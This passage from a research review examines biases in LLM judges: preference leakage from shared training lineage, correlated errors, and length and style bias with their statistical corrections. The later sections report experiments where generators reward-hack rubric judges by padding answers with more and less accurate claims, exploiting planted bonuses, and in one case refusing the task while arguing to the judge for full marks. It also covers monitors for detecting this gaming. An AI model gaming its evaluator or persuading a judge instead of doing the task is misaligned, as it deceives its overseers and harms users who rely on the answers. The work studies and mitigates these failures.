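These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality cannot explain the gap. But every large score involves Gemini. Three human annotators compared answers to 100 of the questions, and relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. The scores near zero show only that GPT-4o and Llama gave similar verdicts, which would happen if both were fair or if both were biased in the same direction.

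### Which relationship and which training method leaked most

Li and colleagues then varied the conditions for one pair, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation of teacher to judge | How the student learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Copying the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Teacher is the judge's student, new prompts | Copying the teacher's answers | 22.3% |
| Teacher is the judge's student, same prompts | Copying the teacher's answers | 19.3% |
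| Same family, same series | Copying the teacher's answers | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | Copying the teacher's answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | Preference training on the teacher's verdicts | 5.2% |
| Same model | Four of the teacher's answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

Leakage was largest when the same model was both teacher and judge, and almost as large in the inheritance condition. There, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for a fresh Mistral model, so the final student was never trained on the judge's own text. Whatever the judge favours survived two rounds of distillation almost intact. The three-point difference between new and old prompts comes from a single pair of students and probably means little. When teacher and judge were different models from the same family, leakage was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared with the older judges, GPT-3.5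 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those are also poorer judges, and erratic verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%, so noise may explain part of the drop.

Training a student to copy the teacher's answers caused far more leakage than preference training, in which the teacher only chose the better of two existing answers. The preference training was a single round on a fixed set of pairs, so the 5.2% is weak evidence about a generator that trains against a judge for hundreds of steps. Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. In each of three model series, the smallest student showed the most leakage, perhaps because small models learn little beyond repeated surface features.

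### What the judge responds to

The judges seemed unable to reliably recognize text from their own student models. When asked whether a text came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time when shown one answer and 30% to 52% when shown two. A small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the text does contain distinguishing features. Leakage therefore looks more like a response to familiar features than deliberate favouritism, though a model's report about authorship is a weak test of what influences its verdict.

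Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing. It was also lower when judges cited completeness as a reason and higher when they cited vaguer qualities such as fairness. To find the features responsible, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was rewritten, to 9.8% when the format was rewritten, and to 11.2% when the wording was rewritten. For Llama and Gemini, rewriting the style or format lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and rewriting the wording barely changed it. Much of the leakage therefore remains, at least when only one feature is removed at a time.

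Warnings to the judge helped even less. The researchers took human-labelled pairs that included an answer from a student of GPT-4, such as the chatbot Vicuna, and measured how much more often the judge erred in favour of GPT-4's side than against it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 when the prompt told the judge to be impartial and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Estimating the bias on similar held-out cases and subtracting it reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but a pipeline owner needs suitable cases to do this.

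In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no leakage. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 5, and none of five judges met the study's criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. The judges scored each answer separately on coarse scales, so a slight preference was less likely to show than in a forced choice. Both models also had the same teacher, so the judges had no student of a different teacher to mark down.

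### Family resemblance without a teacher

A judge can favour models from its own family even if it was not used to train them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open model families by having them judge one another's answers, with no judge scoring its own answers. Each family's answers got more support from the related judge than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The effect remained when the researchers added human verdicts as a control for quality. A simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

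Familiarity seems to account for much of the family effect. A judge assigned each token of text from a model in its own family about twice the probability it assigned a token from an unrelated model, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. The average lift for related models, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a recent AlpacaEval top ten. The effect may not hold for every family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges, and Llama also had the smallest lift in the newer study.

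### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to find shared mistakes, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement assumes that each model is right at its usual rate and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and two models at 80% accuracy, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.097 / 0.347 = 0.28. A κ of zero means that the models agree no more than expected from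 their accuracy. Unlike some older measures, κ does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the generator's accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be lower for larger judges. To prove that similarity raises the score, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a clean way to do that.

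*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. But a judge that falls for the same tempting option as the generator still misses the error.

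Shared lineage explains part of the overlap in errors. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points to the rate of identical errors, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while the rate was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

The same paper used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. A generator then gains a mark wherever it repeats the judge's error and loses one wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a judge is wrong on 20% of questions and a generator is right on a quarter of those, so both are wrong on 15% of all questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 15%, the generator gains 5% and loses 5%, and its overall score is accurate. If they do so on 60% of it, the generator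 gains 9% and its score is 4 points too high. A generator much better than the judge shares few of the judge's errors and is often right where the judge is wrong, so its score is too low. The paper found this pattern throughout, with extra inflation for some models related to the judges.

### Whether newer models are more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The result concerns capability, though, and doesn't show whether newer models make more similar mistakes.

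Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether newer models agree more. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to pick the most important fifth of the sentences in 120 web documents. After accounting for sentence position and length, the overlap was 0.040 between two human readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. But the study could not separate the effects of age and size, and the task has no right answer, so the result concerns taste. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that later releases from six major providers gave more conventional one-word answers, but the trend weakened and lost statistical significance when models were compared within one size class. Stronger models share more mistakes, but it remains unclear whether newer models share more than older ones of equal strength.

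### Choosing a judge from another vendor

A common precaution is to use a judge from a different company. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), for example, excluded the teacher's and the student's model families from its judging panel. This removes the closest relationships in Li and colleagues' table, which showed the most leakage. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) also provides some direct support for the precaution. On three of four biases, GPT-4o corrected a biased Qwen judge's verdicts better than another Qwen model did.

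Using a judge from a different model family does much less against shared mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that the errors of 17 models that read images correlate at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

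Some of this correlation arises because hard questions are hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, controlled for this by using disagreement among human annotators to measure difficulty. Nine judges from seven families all contradicted the human majority on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Independent judges would have produced fewer than one such question on average, and shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's loss of accuracy. Obvious possible causes of the rest are common web text and synthetic text that several vendors have used. None of these studies can separate the effects of the two, because the training data are mostly secret.

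Models from different companies can still share training lineage, because one may have been trained on the other's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI add Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, to the list of developers and name GPT, Gemini and Grok as further sources. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* that DeepSeek's requests included grading against rubrics. If so, a judge may have learned another vendor's grading habits as well as its writing style. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses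 against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the harvested data by around 90% to 99%, but models already trained on such data keep what they learned. A pipeline that pairs a Claude generator with a Qwen judge follows the usual advice to choose a judge from another vendor, but that judge may still have been trained partly on Claude's outputs.

### What a pipeline owner can find out

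Pipeline owners know which model wrote their own fine-tuning data, and developers of open models often name the base model. But Li and colleagues found few publicly documented teacher–student pairs, and vendors rarely disclose which synthetic text went into a model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) carefully separates the training judge from the test judge and calls this design "leakage-free", but states that the term does not cover the models' pre-training data.

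A pipeline owner can more easily check whether two models behave alike than whether they share training lineage. If the owner has a few hundred questions with known answers, they can run both models on them and count identical errors. Goel and colleagues' measure also works for closed models that don't reveal probabilities, if the chosen option is assigned a probability of 1. Without known answers, the owner can give the same outputs to several judges and see whose verdicts differ, although this won't reveal a bias that the judges share.

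In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measure how different two models are using only the text they produce. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. Texts that share patterns compress better together, and a comparison with scrambled copies removes the effect of letter frequencies. On ten separate benchmarks, the chance-corrected rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. The rank correlation was weak, at −0.216 after controls for capability and similarity of meaning, so the method can help an owner choose between candidate judges but cannot show that a judge is independent.

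## How do length, style and checklists earn points that quality has not?

A judge that shares no training lineage with the generator can still overrate an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or full of relevant-looking facts. A generator trained on that judge's scores then learns to write such answers, which is an unplanned form of one-sided adaptation. Researchers first documented this effect for length, which is easy to count, and developed statistical corrections. Experiments from 2026 show that generators also learn to exploit rubrics, which had seemed a more thorough solution because a criterion such as "names the correct dose" leaves less room for the judge's preferences.

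### Length as a hidden reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. Their judges were reward models trained on preferences between answers, not prompted language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of data: web questions with human preferences, technical questions with upvotes, and synthetic dialogues. On the web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

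To isolate the effect of length, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. A generator that had learned to write better answers of a given length would score higher within the bins. On the web questions, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so longer answers accounted for about 98% of the gain. They accounted for 73% on the dialogues and 47% on the technical questions, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

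Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the original generator's 56% of the time on web questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on dialogues. Training with the reward model had reached 58%, 58% and 63%. Length alone does not explain these preferences. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original generator produced longer web answers than length training did (141 tokens against 118), but these won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length apparently changed the content too, perhaps by making answers more descriptive.

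The reward models caused most of the problem. When the researchers balanced the web preference data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. It seems to have learned little from those preferences apart from length.

### Taking length out of a leaderboard

Prompted judges had the same weakness. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers to the same instructions, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models for either as much detail as possible or as few words as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's verbose answers won 64.3% of comparisons with its own standard answers, and its concise answers won 22.9%.

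Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They first fit a logistic regression, which turns a sum of influences into a probability, to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. Because the length of a model's answers varies between instructions, the regression can estimate φ separately from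 the model's strength.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. Suppose a model has a strength term of −0.4 and a φ of 1, and its answer to one instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, the regression gives the model a logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%, chance of winning. With the length term also at zero, the chance falls to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was beating the baseline only because its answer was longer.

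The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models tuned on preferences fell eight places. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two unnamed models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07).

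Setting the term to zero can also remove credit for quality that comes with length. If a good answer needs 400 words and the baseline stops at 200, the regression may treat part of the extra content as padding. The correction also made it possible to cheat by cutting nearly all answers short and keeping only the strongest at full length. The regression then attributes the poor results to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Doctoring GPT-4's answers this way raised their corrected win rate to 25.9%, while their uncorrected rate was 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% by penalising large values of φ.

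LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to Chatbot Arena's human votes and added headings, bold text and lists to the regression. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no other feature exceeded 0.031. Between two equally strong models, one unit of the normalised length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. People reward length too, so a judge may agree with their votes because it shares their bias. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

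*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applied style control to a model judge on Arena-Hard. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the advantage disappeared: the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. A version with extra formatting scored 44.9 without style control and 34.9 with it, about seven points below the ordinary version. Either the formatting made the answers worse or the correction subtracted too much, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. This kind of regression also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure.

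### How strong the biases are in current judges

Recent measurements of verbosity bias disagree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and none had a bias above 0.010. The paper warns against generalising, because it used one comparison prompt and one definition of the bias. *Judging the Judges* used a harder test, in which one answer was an expanded version of the other but no better. On a scale where zero means no preference for the longer version, three of the five judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude scored −0.12. The same four judges almost always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they could recognise missing content.

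The two results are compatible. Ordinary benchmark answers differ in quality as well as length, and quality may determine most verdicts. The answers in a padded pair differ almost only in length. Training probably resembles the padded pairs more closely, because one generator's answers to the same prompt may be almost equally good.

A preference for longer answers can also reflect a broader preference for answers that offer more information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that read images as well as text. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance. The judges did little better than a rule that always picks the more informative answer, which would score 68% on the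 original data and 50% on the modified data.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that leading models used as judges have given credit to nearly empty answers, even when the judge had a reference answer for comparison.

### A rubric as a training reward

The main test of whether rubrics solve the problem comes from the data company Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained generators on rubric scores and checked the results with a reference judge. For each answer, the training judge decides whether each criterion k holds (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0). The reward is

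R = [Σ w_k g_k (over criteria with positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over criteria with negative weights)] / Σ |w_k| (over all criteria).

Suppose a rubric awards 5 points for naming the right drug and 3 for giving the dose, and assigns a weight of −2 to recommending an unsafe combination. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the unsafe combination earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Unlike HealthBench's formula, this one gives credit for avoiding a penalty. But every criterion in the training data had a positive weight, so no answer earned that credit in training.

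The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 12,519 training prompts in medicine and 19,806 in science. The researchers did two training runs per subject, one with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap, weak judge and one with gpt-oss-120b as a strong judge. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. All the judges used the same rubrics and grading prompt.

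Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The gap looked smaller when both judges were compared with human experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. On macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge scored about 80, similar to the panel's members, which scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Someone choosing a training judge on this evidence might reasonably have picked the weak one because it was cheaper.

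### Credit that the panel rejects

Training brought out a much larger difference between the two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it with an exploitation rate, calculated every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

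If the newly credited criteria carry 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 26 of them, the rate is 65%. This estimate is cautious because all three panel members must reject a criterion for it to count.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter generator, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points.

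The rise may overstate how much the generator learned to exploit the judge. When a generator stops improving, its answers still vary from one checkpoint to the next, and so do the judge's errors. Some criteria will switch from unmet to met by chance, and with few real gains left, these switches make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria. But other measurements show the generator getting worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same generator rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The generator trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended close to that score.

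### How judges come to accept unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that covered only some of them. For example, a criterion might require the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and a warning about alcohol, and the judge might mark it as met when the answer gives only the dose.

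In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never said. For example, a criterion might require the answer to state that antibiotics do not work against viruses. If the answer only recommends rest and fluids for a cold, the judge may take this to imply that antibiotics would not help and mark the criterion as met.

The remaining 29% were loose matches, in which the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic. If a criterion requires an explanation of why there are two high tides a day, the judge might accept a paragraph saying that the Moon causes tides.

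The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Generators apparently produced more text of a kind that both judges tended to read too generously, rather than finding a new trick that worked on only one judge. However, the panel helped define these errors, because GPT-5.4 was one of its members.

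### A signal for when to stop

A developer could stop training when the panel's score peaks, but running three frontier judges on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. The training judge's score can't show when to stop, because under the weak judge it kept rising until training ended or nearly ended. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require a judge, called the self-internalisation gap.

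At each checkpoint, the generator writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the generator finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less likely when the generator can't see the rubric. A gap of −0.2 means that the typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the generator writes without the rubric much as it would if it could read it. That is a demanding target, because in medicine the panel gave the original generator 0.75 when it could see the rubric, twice the best score that weak-judge training achieved without it.

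In each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap levelled off or reversed midway through training, while under the strong judge it kept closing to the end. Measuring the gap requires the generator's token probabilities, which anyone training the model can access. In the weak-judge medical run, stopping at the best moment would have preserved about two points out of 100 on the panel's score and saved the cost of the remaining training.

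The gap measures how closely the generator's writing meets the rubric's criteria, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

### More criteria met, worse answers

The strong judge's training runs had this kind of fault. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of three models to compare the original medical generator with the one trained under the strong judge on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubrics. The panel reached a clear majority verdict in both conditions on 432 prompts. On these, it preferred the trained generator 86% of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original 82% of the time when it didn't.

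The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Original generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that reward it for being correct throughout or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. Over training, the share of criteria the generator met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

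Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see whether the two trends were connected, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was essentially uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). On this evidence, the generator was no less careful about each claim when it met more criteria, but it made more claims and therefore more false ones, which matters to a patient who acts on one of them.

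These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that they prove a cause. The comparison without rubrics also favored concise answers, because its instructions asked the panel to rate conciseness and relevance and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A panel with different instructions might have penalized length less. Still, all three judges found that factual correctness had fallen, which matters at any length. The result was milder on HealthBench prompts, where the panel without rubrics preferred the original on 57% of the prompts with a clear verdict and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

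A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall medical quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. Science quality fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

### Planting a known bias

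In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or the moment when a generator begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a bias of their choosing. One judge gives a normal rubric score, a second judge looks for a particular feature, and the reward adds the two:

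reward = normal score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The planted features were certain words, a particular output format, blessings, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each feature on each of two datasets: VerInstruct, which covers instruction following, and HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the reward had clearly diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

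The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It began doing so at very different times, and Wang and colleagues traced the difference to how often the feature appeared in successful answers early in training. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one.

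| Planted feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Output format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that did not cause the success. A feature common in good answers therefore spreads before the bonus has had much effect, whereas the bonus for a feature found mainly in poor answers must first outweigh their lower normal score. In the two runs without hacking, the generator may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. Length and thoroughness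 are common in good answers, so if this explanation is right, biases toward them would be among the easiest to discover. Six runs with one small model are not much evidence, but the pattern held when the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

After its discovery, a bias spread more slowly if the feature was harder to produce. When simply told to use each feature, the generator produced the required format 66% of the time and each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. The format bias spread the slowest.

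Exploiting these biases reduced the models' real ability. Training with the normal score alone raised the generator's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while adding the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On a separate instruction-following test, all three hacked VerInstruct models did worse than the model did before training.

CHERRL can also test methods for detecting hacking, because the points at which hacking starts are known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones to estimate when a suspicious habit began. When the agent could not see how the reward was composed, its best version was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at each step in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A habit such as a stock phrase looks harmless until it appears in many answers. All six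 runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, detect gaming by making controlled changes to features such as an answer's format, checking that the meaning has survived, and measuring how much the score moves. On 1,200 human-labelled examples from language models, their method caught 78.6% of the cases of gaming, and 74.2% of the cases it flagged were gaming.

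### Leaving out criteria at random

A criterion that counts at every training step gives the generator a fixed target. If opening every answer with a tidy summary satisfies "well organised", the generator earns that point on every prompt whose rubric contains the criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such habits less reliable. At each step, their method ignores a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

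Random omission does not change which answers training favours on average. If each criterion drops out with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and the algorithm's normalisation cancels that out. The method works by adding noise, and the variance of that noise is

f(1 − f) × Σ w_k² δ_k²,

where δ_k is the answer's lead on criterion k. Take two answers that are both six points ahead of their group, one through a single criterion worth six points and the other through six criteria worth one point each. At f = 0.5, the variance is 9 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. The reward for a single trick is therefore much noisier than the reward for a broadly better answer, and noisy rewards are harder to learn from. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

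In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to check the results on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score from Claude peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. By then every science answer hit the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

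With half the criteria left out, the average score late in training was 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4% without dropout, and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2%. Training reward barely changed, falling from 98.0% to 97.6% in medicine and rising slightly in science. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was too much, and the medical score ended half a point below the run without dropout. At 50%, dropping similarly worded criteria together added another 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine, probably because a near-duplicate can otherwise keep rewarding the same habit.

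The science result is more convincing than the medical one. Yang and colleagues repeated only one configuration, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria left out. Its two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, while the single run without dropout scored 23.2%. The three-point difference between the identical runs is as large as any medical gain from this form of dropout.

Dropout also slowed the decline, but peak scores were similar with and without it. At its peak, the science model trained without dropout scored well above the dropout model at step 600. A developer who can find the peak, using a reference judge or the self-internalisation gap, therefore gains more by stopping there than by adding dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer must keep training without knowing where the peak is.

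It also remedies only judge errors, not incomplete rubrics. Claude also scored the answers against rubrics, so the experiment could not detect damage that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, giving them more weight, or updating the rubric as the generator changes, but they tested none of these. An existing method, RIFL, adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known faults, but Yang and colleagues point out that somebody has to write them.

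## Can a generator learn to persuade its judge?

Generators trained on rubrics pad their answers, but the answers still address the user's question. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, a generator learned to write for the judge instead. Its outputs consisted of a refusal to do the task and an argument that the refusal deserved full marks. Nobody had instructed it to do this, so it is another case of one-sided adaptation. It is more worrying than padding because the outputs also received high scores from a much larger reference judge, which is meant to expose reward hacking.

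### Judges with and without reasoning

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and small Qwen3 models learned from these scores to act as training judges. Some of them, the non-reasoning judges, learned to give the number at once. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

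r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the reference judge's score and ŝ is the small judge's. A judge that is three points off earns 0.89, and one that is nine points off earns nothing. This second stage mainly taught the judges to keep to the format. Before it, 5–10% of their verdicts were malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

Three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, with eight outputs per prompt. The reference judge scored their progress on 1,000 held-out prompts.

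Training with non-reasoning judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to the familiar reward hacking. Most generators reached the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. With larger training judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Penalizing generators for drifting away from the original model did not prevent the collapse.

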